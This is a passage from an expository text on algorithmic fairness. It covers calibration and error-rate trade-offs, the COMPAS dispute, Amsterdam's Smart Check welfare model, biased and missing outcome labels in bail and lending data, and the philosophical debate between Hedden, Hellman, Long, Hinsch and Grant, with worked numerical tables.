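| False negative rate | 203/440 = 46% | 129/280 = 46% |

The new scores are calibrated, one cut-off applies to everyone, and each error rate is the same in both groups. Precision differs, at 60% in group A and 43% in group B, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

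Two conditions determine whether such scores exist. First, in each group, the event rate must be at or above the cut-off among flagged people and below it among the others. Second, the error rates must be achievable in both groups with the available data. The example meets the first condition, since 60% and 43% are above the 40% cut-off, while 34% and 20% are below it. With a cut-off of 50% it would fail, and the only way to equalise the error rates would be to flag nobody. Better data raise the ROC curves and so allow more combinations of error rates.

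COMPAS also passes this test. Reich and Vijaykumar set the cut-off at 54%, which treats a false positive as 1.17 times as bad as a false negative. This removed the racial gaps in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The result fits the earlier calculation from ProPublica's counts, in which equal error rates gave precision of 68% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, both above the cut-off.

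The method reduces accuracy. With the original scores, the court in the example would have missed 240 offenders and flagged 320 harmless people, while with the new scores it misses 332 and flags 361. Random selection again harms the 154 people drawn from group B, since their records imply a risk of 20% but the court sees 43%. A judge who could see the original scores would have good reason to ignore the new ones, so the method works only if the developer keeps the originals from the judge.

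Changing the decision rule caused a smaller loss in lending. Reich and Vijaykumar used an American survey with over 1,800 facts about each household to predict who would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. Their imagined lender approves only people who are at least about 90% likely to pay. It counts refusing someone who would pay as a loss of 1 and lending to someone who would default as a loss of 10.

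| Scores | Good payers refused, more and less educated | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all information | 20.5% and 33.9% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal refusal of good payers | 27.3% and 27.3% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, sensitive information left out | 39.7% and 48.2% | 0.591 |

Equalising refusals raised the lender's loss by about 3% and led to more refusals for good payers with more education. Keeping the scores calibrated added no loss beyond that of separate thresholds. Leaving out sensitive information, which many developers regard as the fair option, was worse for the lender and for good payers in both groups.

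### Changing the consequences

In Penn and Patty's model, giving each group different stakes in the decision can make their base rates equal, but the stakes may have to differ a lot. Suppose a tax authority clears 75% of people who comply and 25% of those who don't. The burden of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. A negative burden means a person would rather comply anyway. If nothing depended on the decision, 50% of group X and 16% of group Y would comply. If being cleared is worth 2 to everyone, complying has an expected gain of 2 × (75% − 25%) = 1, and compliance rises to 84% in group X and 50% in group Y. Making it worth 4 to members of group Y raises their compliance to 84% as well. Precision is then equal, but being cleared is worth twice as much to group Y as to group X.

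The authority could double the stakes with either a larger reward or a larger fine. People in the model would behave the same way in both cases, but taxpayers would pay for the reward, while members of group Y would pay the fine. Penn and Patty point to means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income as familiar policies that attach different consequences to the same decision. But those policies depend on what a person can afford, so they are easier to defend than a fine that depends on race.

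Separate stakes can always equalise the base rates without discouraging anyone from complying, but equal stakes only sometimes can. If burdens in group X were twice as spread out, making clearance worth 4 to everyone would bring compliance to 84% in both groups. But if group Y's burdens were centred on −1 instead, equal stakes could equalise the base rates only by punishing compliance. Compliance would fall from 50% and 84% to 16% in both groups. The authority would then meet every statistical measure of fairness, but its policy would have led most people to break the rules.

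### One method in eight settings

Separate thresholds are easier to adopt than any of these schemes, since an agency can add them to a finished model. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested standard software for doing this in eight evaluations, two of which used the same law school data. The software tried to equalise the share of each group for whom the model predicted the event. These are the gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest shares, in percentage points, for models that combine many small decision trees:

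| Data | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school (passing the bar exam) | 35.1 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, groups of at least 30 people | 36.1 | 20.0 |
| Income, groups of at least 30 people | 30.2 | 7.8 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Health care use | 9.2 | 1.3 |
| Consumer loans | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Farm loans | 0.9 | 3.1 |

Across all model types, the software narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 points. It widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases that started below 5 points, so an agency should measure the gap before trying to narrow it.

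Most of the failures with large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American, and a rate for one person can only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, the software helped in 13 of the 14 cases. In the remaining case, the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. The model had almost memorised its training data, and the software had chosen thresholds on those same data. With thresholds chosen on other data, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

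On the law school data, three models narrowed the gap by almost the same proportion, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and another lost 16.

The consumer loans show how an equal ratio can mislead. The model had predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the two rates were almost equal, because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those predictions were wrong. The fairness rule may not be the main cause of the increase, because the software also switched to thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy, and Narla did not test that change separately.

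### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam changed its training data rather than its thresholds, then tested the resulting model on real applicants. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations, and that the model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding nationality, gender and age.

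Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the original model for people with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

As in the COMPAS dispute, flags are more reliable for the minority, but the minority also has more false positives. The city chose to equalise the last row, which it called the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected equal precision as too narrowly focused on efficiency.

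The city's measure divides the number of people wrongly flagged by everyone in the group, while the false positive rate divides it by only those who did nothing wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, it would have met its standard exactly, but the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants.

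To reduce the gap, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among applications that merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among applications that did not merit it, the city did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and wrongdoing in the data, so the model relied less on facts that stood in for nationality. The same formula and cut-off still applied to everyone.

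The correction worked on past applications. The original model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, while the new one wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the Western and non-Western groups. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, nevertheless said that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

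In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. Investigations increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

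Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have led to fewer investigations, but the low cut-off would not explain why the bias changed direction. Chance may have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the true rate of wrongful flags had been about 13% for both, a difference of 22% or more would have arisen by chance about one time in eight.

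In early November 2023, an adviser who had followed the project recommended ending it. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he thought the city had not shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The responsible city official stopped the pilot later that month. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some staff had wanted another year to improve the model. Instead, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

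## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

The impossibility results apply when base rates differ between groups. But court data record arrests instead of crimes, and only for people a judge released. Lenders see defaults only on approved loans. If police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, or judges release fewer of its members, the recorded base rates can differ even when the real ones don't.

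### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose 40% of each of two groups offend. Police arrest 75% of offenders in a heavily policed group and 50% in a lightly policed one, so the recorded base rates are 30% and 20%. Each group has 1,000 people, half with a 60% risk of offending and half with a 20% risk. A tool that learns from arrests would give them these scores:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
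|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk of offending | 45% | 30% |
| People with a 20% risk of offending | 15% | 10% |

The scores are calibrated for arrests, but they understate offending by a quarter in the heavily policed group and by half in the other. A court that detained everyone with a score of at least 40% would detain half of the heavily policed group and nobody from the other, although both groups are equally risky.

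At a threshold of 25%, the court would flag the higher-risk half of each group and so treat the groups identically. An auditor who checked the flags against arrests would still find a disparity:

| | Offences, either group | Arrests, heavily policed | Arrests, lightly policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 225/500 = 45% | 150/500 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 33% | 275/700 = 39% | 350/800 = 44% |
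| False negative rate | 100/400 = 25% | 75/300 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |

Flagged offenders who escape arrest count as false positives in the data. These offenders, 75 in the heavily policed group and 150 in the other, lower the measured precision and raise the measured false positive rate. The measured false negative rate is correct only because police in this example arrest flagged and unflagged offenders at the same rate.

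Removing the recorded disparity in false positive rates would create a real disparity in false negative rates. To lower the lightly policed group's recorded false positive rate to 39%, the court would have to stop flagging about 51 of that group's higher-risk members. The group's real false negative rate would then rise to 33%, compared with 25% in the other group.

### COMPAS with equal reoffending

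Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, asked how errors of this kind could change conclusions about whether COMPAS is fair. They had reason to suspect such errors, at least for drug crimes, because surveys they cite suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

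In one test they assumed that the records were right for Black defendants, and that enough white defendants had reoffended without being arrested to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. In ProPublica's original counts, that means about 295 hidden reoffenders among 2,454 white defendants. The results depend on how many of the 295 COMPAS had flagged:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
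|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| White defendants, as recorded | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| White, if COMPAS flagged none of the 295 | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| White, if it flagged 52%, as it did for arrested white reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| White, if it flagged them all | 5% | 37% | 94% |

The base rates are now equal, but the error rates still differ widely. The gap in false positive rates would shrink only if COMPAS had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates would shrink only if it had flagged more than 52%. It can't have done both, so one or both gaps must be at least as large as recorded.

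If reoffenders who were never arrested resembled those who were, the gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 percentage points to 28. A flag would also be much less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones, so COMPAS would fail Northpointe's own measure of fairness as well as ProPublica's.

A small number of unrecorded reoffenders could also change a finding about calibration. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test if just 20 white defendants had reoffended without being recorded. This is a worst case, because all 20 would need a score of 8, where the recorded difference between the groups was already largest. But if about 7% of white defendants were unrecorded reoffenders, COMPAS might fail a regression test whatever their scores.

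Unrecorded offenses can also make a calibrated tool look miscalibrated. A tool that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records overstated white offenders' risk of a new arrest relative to Black offenders'. But if about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, with the right spread of scores, the tool could have been calibrated for reoffending. In that case, an agency that adjusted the tool to fit the arrest data would have introduced a bias.

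### Arrests for violent crime

Many researchers trust arrests for violence more, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Victims' descriptions of offenders also roughly match the racial make-up of the people police arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this trust is justified, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Police made an arrest in 56% of the cases with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender.

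| Share of incidents leading to an arrest | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

This is the reverse of the pattern for drugs, and geography explains much of it. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, police made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. In most of the states, agencies with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests less often. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. They can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

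The data also don't establish whether police treat otherwise similar offenders differently. In the researchers' regressions, the direction of the racial difference depended on which incidents they included. An earlier study by Lantz and Wenger found that when Black and white people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. All these figures also leave out crimes that police never hear about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes.

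A risk tool predicts whether a person will be arrested at least once over some period, so the racial gap in arrests per crime can exaggerate the problem. Someone who commits three simple assaults has three chances of being arrested. If those chances were independent, the rates in the table would give a 92% chance of at least one arrest for a white offender and 81% for a Black one. That gap is 11 points, compared with 14 for people who commit one assault.

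The evidence therefore doesn't support a single correction for race. A general score that counts drug arrests may overstate Black defendants' relative risk, while a violence score may understate it. Differences between crimes may matter more than race. A tool trained on arrests would tend to underestimate sex offenders' risk, because rape leads to an arrest much less often than assault does.

Credit data can have the same fault. Blattner and Nelson point out that some lenders don't report missed payments to the main credit bureaus. If one group borrows more from those lenders, its recorded default rate will be too low.

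### Outcomes nobody observes

Outcomes are missing for detained defendants and refused loan applicants. Computer scientists call this the problem of "selective labels", because an outcome, or label, is available only for people an earlier decision-maker selected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never happen for people who were turned down. In bail and lending, most of the missing outcomes never happened.

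Take the same two groups of 1,000, but suppose police now catch every offender. The court releases all 500 lower-risk people in each group. It also releases 100 of the 500 higher-risk people in the first group and 250 in the second, chosen at random. An auditor then tests a tool that flags the higher-risk half:

| | Everyone, either group | Released, first group | Released, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
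| Base rate | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 9% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 63% | 40% |

The groups are identical, so the court's decisions created all the differences in the data on released people. Those data show the same pattern as in the COMPAS dispute, with similar precision, different base rates and unequal error rates.

If the court really chose at random among people with the same score, the auditor can easily recover the correct rates by counting each released high scorer in the first group five times, because each represents five people. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", meaning that the recorded facts account for any link between a person's outcome and whether anyone observed it.

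But judges also see things the data don't contain, such as a relative in court who promises to drive the defendant to the next hearing. Suppose judges used such information to release the 100 safest high scorers in the first group, who had a 40% risk. Counting each of them five times would give the tool a precision of 40% instead of 60%.

A more cautious auditor could assume nothing about the people detained. Anywhere from none to all of the first group's 400 might have offended, so the false positive rate could be anywhere from 9% to 52%, a range usually too wide to settle an argument about fairness. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show that, under some conditions, they can still construct a replacement tool that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.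 They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes.

### New York's bail judges

New York City assigns its bail judges to shifts by rotation, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a lenient or a strict judge more or less by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, used this to estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, meaning missing court or being arrested again before trial. Their data covered 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, decided by 268 judges.

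If a judge released everyone, that judge's records would show the misconduct rate for all defendants. No judge released everyone, but some released 85% or more. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. They did this separately for Black and white defendants. Judges in the same court at the same time saw similar defendants, so differences in misconduct rates between judges should mostly reflect whom they released.

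They then tested an algorithm that they had trained on released defendants, without using race, and set to release 73% of all defendants, as the judges had. To find its error rates, they drew a second pair of curves for the share of released defendants who misbehaved and whom the algorithm would also have released. At 100%, these curves reached 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing by the estimated misconduct rates gives the false negative rates, and the other measures follow from the algorithm's release rates:

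| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct among released defendants | 26.6% | 33.2% |
| Estimated misconduct if everyone were released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| False negative rate | 65% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 17% |
| Precision | 56% | 70% |

The conflict takes a different form here than in Broward County. The false positive rates are too close to distinguish with this data, but the false negative rates differ by about 16 points. Among defendants who would miss court or be arrested again, the algorithm would release a much larger share of the white defendants.

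Arnold and colleagues combine the two error rates into a single figure. On average, the algorithm would release white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about three-quarters of the raw 10.4-point gap in release rates. A simpler model based on the PSA's inputs gave a gap of 6.7 points. They call this kind of gap discrimination, which assumes that error-rate balance is the right standard.

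Using only released defendants would have reduced the 7.9-point gap by 1.2 points, so selection had little effect on this measure, even though it hid much of the misconduct. But some of the underlying estimates depend on the shape of the curve. In the longer version of the paper, the gap in misconduct rates is 9 points with the most flexible curve and 6.2 with a straight line, compared with 6.6 among released defendants. It is therefore unclear whether correcting for selection widens the difference in base rates. The same figures imply a gap in false negative rates of 11 to 27 points.

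The method also doesn't correct for unequal policing. About 72% of the recorded misconduct involved a new arrest, so if police were quicker to arrest Black defendants, the estimates would include that bias for both detained and released people.

The judges did no better at treating similar defendants alike. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to judges treating white and Black defendants differently when they had the same misconduct potential.

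*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), a follow-up, uses the same natural experiment to build a better tool. A conventional score was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. Correcting for the missing outcomes cut the score's squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed this gap. To remove the gap, the researchers adjusted the inputs. For example, they estimated how much more common an earlier felony conviction was among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtracted the difference.

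Arnold and colleagues call the result a rare "free lunch", because the new score is both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one. But the gain in accuracy came from correcting for selection, and the adjustment for race that made the score fairer then slightly reduced accuracy. Because misconduct rates differ by race, a score that removes the gap can't also be calibrated for each race.

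### Guessing about refused applicants

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether applicants they refused would have defaulted, a practice called "reject inference". A bad estimate can create or conceal a difference between groups. In the earlier lending example, the true default rates were 16% in group A and 22% in group B, and the lender approved only applicants with a 10% risk. If it ignored the applicants it refused, it would find a default rate of 10% in both groups. If it counted them all as defaulters, it would find rates of 37% and 64%.

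*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested guesses about whether refused applicants would have defaulted, using loans that the online lender Monedo had approved at random. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798 on these loans, or 0.804 when training gave more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the whole pool. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter reduced the AUC to 0.668, while the paper's own method, which infers outcomes for only some refused applicants, reached 0.817.

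Missing outcomes caused more trouble when the lender was evaluating a score. Tests on only accepted applicants typically missed the true AUC by 0.12, and the researchers warn that such tests are too optimistic. They came within about 0.01 of the true AUC by using existing scores to repeatedly assign likely outcomes to refused applicants. The experiment measured accuracy and profit, not fairness, but error rates by race depend on the same missing outcomes.

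Blattner and Nelson judge refused mortgage applicants by how they repaid their other debts. This method uses real behaviour, but it depends on what counts as a default. Counting a single missed credit card payment as a default would identify more of the people who would default on a mortgage, but also many who wouldn't. They chose payments at least 90 days late, which are a more reliable sign but miss more cases. The method can also understate risk, because someone who keeps up with a car loan might have fallen behind if they also had a mortgage.

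### What a different outcome changes

None of this affects the proofs. Chouldechova's identity is true of arrests, convictions, crimes or any other yes-or-no outcome, provided that every term in it refers to the same one. But correcting the outcome can greatly change how far apart two groups' false positive rates must be when their precision and false negative rates are equal, as these invented cases show:

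| Offending rate, groups 1 and 2 | Share of offenders arrested | Recorded base rate | Required FPR ratio, arrests | Required FPR ratio, offences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 40% | 75% and 50% | 30% and 20% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 40% and 20% | 50% and 75% | 20% and 15% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 30% and 25% | 60% and 80% | 18% and 20% | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The conflict disappears in the first row, nearly doubles in the second, and changes direction in the third. Even in the first row, making use of the equal base rates would require a new tool or a new threshold, because the tool trained on arrests would still give equally risky people different scores.

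An agency can sometimes avoid the problem by predicting an outcome it records more reliably. Courts, for example, know who missed a hearing, and that record doesn't depend on what the police do. But missing a hearing is little evidence that someone is dangerous, and courts still can't observe whether the people they detained would have missed one.

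## Which measure should give way

Better outcome data can change the gap between two groups' base rates but seldom closes it, so a court or lender still has to give up at least one measure. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about which. Some would keep calibration and let the error rates differ. Others see unequal error rates as a sign of injustice that calibration doesn't justify, and still others think it a mistake to judge a court or bank by such statistics at all.

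### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) makes the best-known case for giving up every fairness measure except calibration, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. In Hedden's example, one lottery gives each person a biased coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and a second lottery sends each person to room A or room B. A program must predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 50%.

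Each room has 20 people. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, and count a prediction of heads as a positive:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
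| Average score, people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Precision | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share flagged | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |

The rooms differ on every measure except the base rate. Room A's coins are further from 50%, so they are easier to predict.

Hedden argues that the program is perfectly fair to people in both rooms, since nobody could predict better and the room plays no part in the prediction. The program violates ten of the eleven fairness criteria he collects from the literature. He concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, because a perfectly fair program can violate each of them. The program satisfies the eleventh, calibration within groups.

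However, a program that reads the true chances is always calibrated, so the coin example can't test whether calibration is necessary. Hedden defends calibration for a separate reason. If a score of 60% corresponded to different risks in two groups, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group, and he thinks that amounts to treating people differently because of their group.

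### Replies to the coin case

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. A coin's label describes that coin, while a tool like COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from the behaviour of other people with similar records. The four argue that this difference matters morally, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for predictions about people.

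Hedden partly anticipates the objection. He imagines using any calibrated tool that predicts reoffending and assigning the defendants to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the tool has not treated anyone unfairly because of their room. This answers the worry that people are less predictable than coins, but not the worry about groups, because a room has no history and does nothing to shape the records of the people in it. Hedden acknowledges that race differs in both respects, but says he needs only one counterexample.

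One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates between groups, but few people care about a claim that broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, by the law professor Deborah Hellman, describes a view held by Lazar and Stone that the coin example doesn't refute. They think a tool's poorer performance for a disadvantaged group can be unfair because of past injustice to that group, even if the same gap would be harmless in some imaginary world. Equal error rates could then matter between Black and white defendants in Florida but not between the rooms in the coin example.

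Another objection is that the example builds in fairness by handing out the coins by lottery, which is not how schooling, jobs or police attention were distributed. Hedden's version with real defendants drops the lottery and allows their records to reflect injustice, but he attributes the unfairness to society, not the tool. He compares the problem to a charge for driving into a city at rush hour, which is hardest on poorer drivers. The better answer is to keep the charge and cut poorer people's taxes, but this works only if the tax cut happens. Hedden accepts that it may be politically impossible, and that an agency may then have good reason to change or abandon a tool that is itself fair. His argument therefore defends the fairness of the prediction, but not necessarily of the detention that follows from it.

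He also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves. For example, a gap might be the first sign that a county had added points to one group's scores. How strong that evidence is depends on the base rates and on how many people in each group have outcomes that are easy to predict.

Calibration also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's objection that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. In Broward County, a COMPAS score of 7 meant nearly the same risk for Black and white defendants, but not for women and men. A judge interpreting a Black woman's score of 7 must first decide which of her groups' risk figures to use. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring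 as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, conclude that fairness requires calibration only in some cases.

Keeping a prediction calibrated can also require using group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of people with unlabeled coins. Each person's coin has a 10% chance of landing heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. A program that ignores the rooms can't be calibrated in both. Hedden would be inclined to let the program use the rooms rather than give up calibration.

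### What to believe and what to do

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman defends a role for error rates. She argues that calibration and precision concern what a judge should believe, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does.

She illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a mother finds a bat in her house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that her baby has rabies, but recommends injections because untreated rabies is fatal. In the second, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but find him liable if Bill sues, because a civil case requires only that the claim be more likely than not. Her belief is the same in both trials, but the verdicts differ because the harm from a mistake differs.

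The examples show that belief isn't enough to settle what to do, but errors in belief can still cause harm. The juror needs an accurate probability, because if the 75% were really 40%, she should find for John in both trials. One version of the two-score example had equal error rates, but a score of 60% meant a risk of 68% in group A and 51% in group B. A court that trusted those scores and detained people at a risk of 55% or more would detain members of group B who scored 60%, even though their actual risk was below its threshold, so miscalibration would lead directly to unequal treatment.

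Hellman doesn't ask for equal error rates either. She compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, because it seems to reflect how a rule weighs the two mistakes. Airport security accepts many needless searches to avoid missing one bomber. Criminal courts follow the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Nobody would doubt that courts were discriminating if they convicted Black defendants on the civil standard of proof and white defendants on the criminal one. In ProPublica's data the ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though missing a reoffender were the worse mistake when the defendant is Black, and a false alarm the worse mistake when the defendant is white.

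Hellman concedes that this appearance can mislead. The ratio also depends on the strength of the evidence against the people in each group, so the same standard can produce very different ratios for different groups. In the original two-score example, a single threshold gives a ratio of 2.4 in group A and 0.2 in group B. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1.

She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate. An agency should spend more on checking whether its data exaggerate one group's offending, and should ask whether using the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Suppose leaving school early predicts reoffending, and many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. Counting this against them uses one wrong to justify another, even if the prediction is accurate. The same is true when a parole board holds a prisoner longer because he was abused as a child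 and such prisoners reoffend more often.

The coin case does not refute this position, since Hedden also allows error rates to count as evidence. But the position leaves open what a county should do if it checks its data, finds them sound, and still has a tool that flags harmless Black defendants twice as often. Hellman's reason against compounding injustice would then count against using the tool, but she holds that other reasons can outweigh it, and one such reason is that a released defendant might harm someone.

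### The case against equal false positive rates

The philosopher Robert Long goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. Any procedure based on predictions exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision. In his view, a fair procedure sets its threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone exposed to that risk. The scores must also be calibrated so that the threshold means the same thing for everyone, but the false positive rates don't have to be equal.

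His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only people's stride lengths, which predict height equally well for men and women. They exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or more. This wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women and 40 of the 80 men who are not too tall, giving false positive rates of 20% and 50%. To equalise the rates, the organisers would have to admit some men while excluding women with the same stride and the same chance of being too tall.

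The group with the higher base rate usually has the higher false positive rate. Long presents this as inevitable, but that group would have no false positives if everyone in it had a risk just under the threshold. His main point is still right. Equal false positive rates generally require different thresholds for each group, and someone then has to explain to two people with the same risk why they were held to different ones.

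Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, objects to the false positive rate itself. This rate is the chance that someone known to be harmless is flagged, but nobody who needs a prediction knows who is harmless. If a bank did know that a flagged applicant would repay, the chance that the flag was wrong would be 100%. The sensible estimate of that chance uses all the information available, including the flag, and equals one minus the precision. An innocent airline passenger knows more than the security staff do, but Hinsch denies that the staff must always act on what only the passenger can know. In lending, the applicant is often as uncertain about the future as the bank.

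Hinsch concludes that equal predictive values are the only formal test of whether a procedure discriminates. He also worries that if regulators accept every measure as equally valid, companies can choose whichever one suits them. Requiring equal predictive values is stricter than requiring calibration, and the coin program fails the stricter test because its precision is 75% in one room and 60% in the other. By Hinsch's test, the program would be discriminatory even though it reads the labels correctly. Anyone persuaded by the coin example therefore has to reject his criterion as well as equal error rates.

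Hinsch also argues from the position of someone deciding about a person who has already been flagged. A county choosing a tool has not yet flagged anyone, and it can reasonably ask how many harmless residents the tool will flag, and in which neighbourhoods. He allows for that question but treats it as a matter of distributive justice, which requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and fit a just distribution overall.

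### A revised version of equalized odds

In 2023, David Gray Grant published a defence of equalized odds that changes what counts as an error. In the ordinary version, a court that releases someone with a 5% risk has made a false negative if that person reoffends. Grant instead judges the decision by whether the person qualified for release at the time, which in a case like this depends on how dangerous they really were, not on what they later did. In his version, equally qualified people should have the same chance of release in every group.

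The coin program passes this test. It predicts heads for everyone whose coin favours heads, so by Grant's standard it makes no mistakes in either room. A lender with poor information about one group fails the test. In the earlier example, the lender refused a quarter of the applicants with thin credit files whose true risk was 10%, but none of the equally safe applicants with full files.

Grant calls the underlying problem "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who is low-risk has trouble proving it. This explains why unequal errors can seem unjust even when the scores are calibrated, without implying that the predictions in the coin example are unfair.

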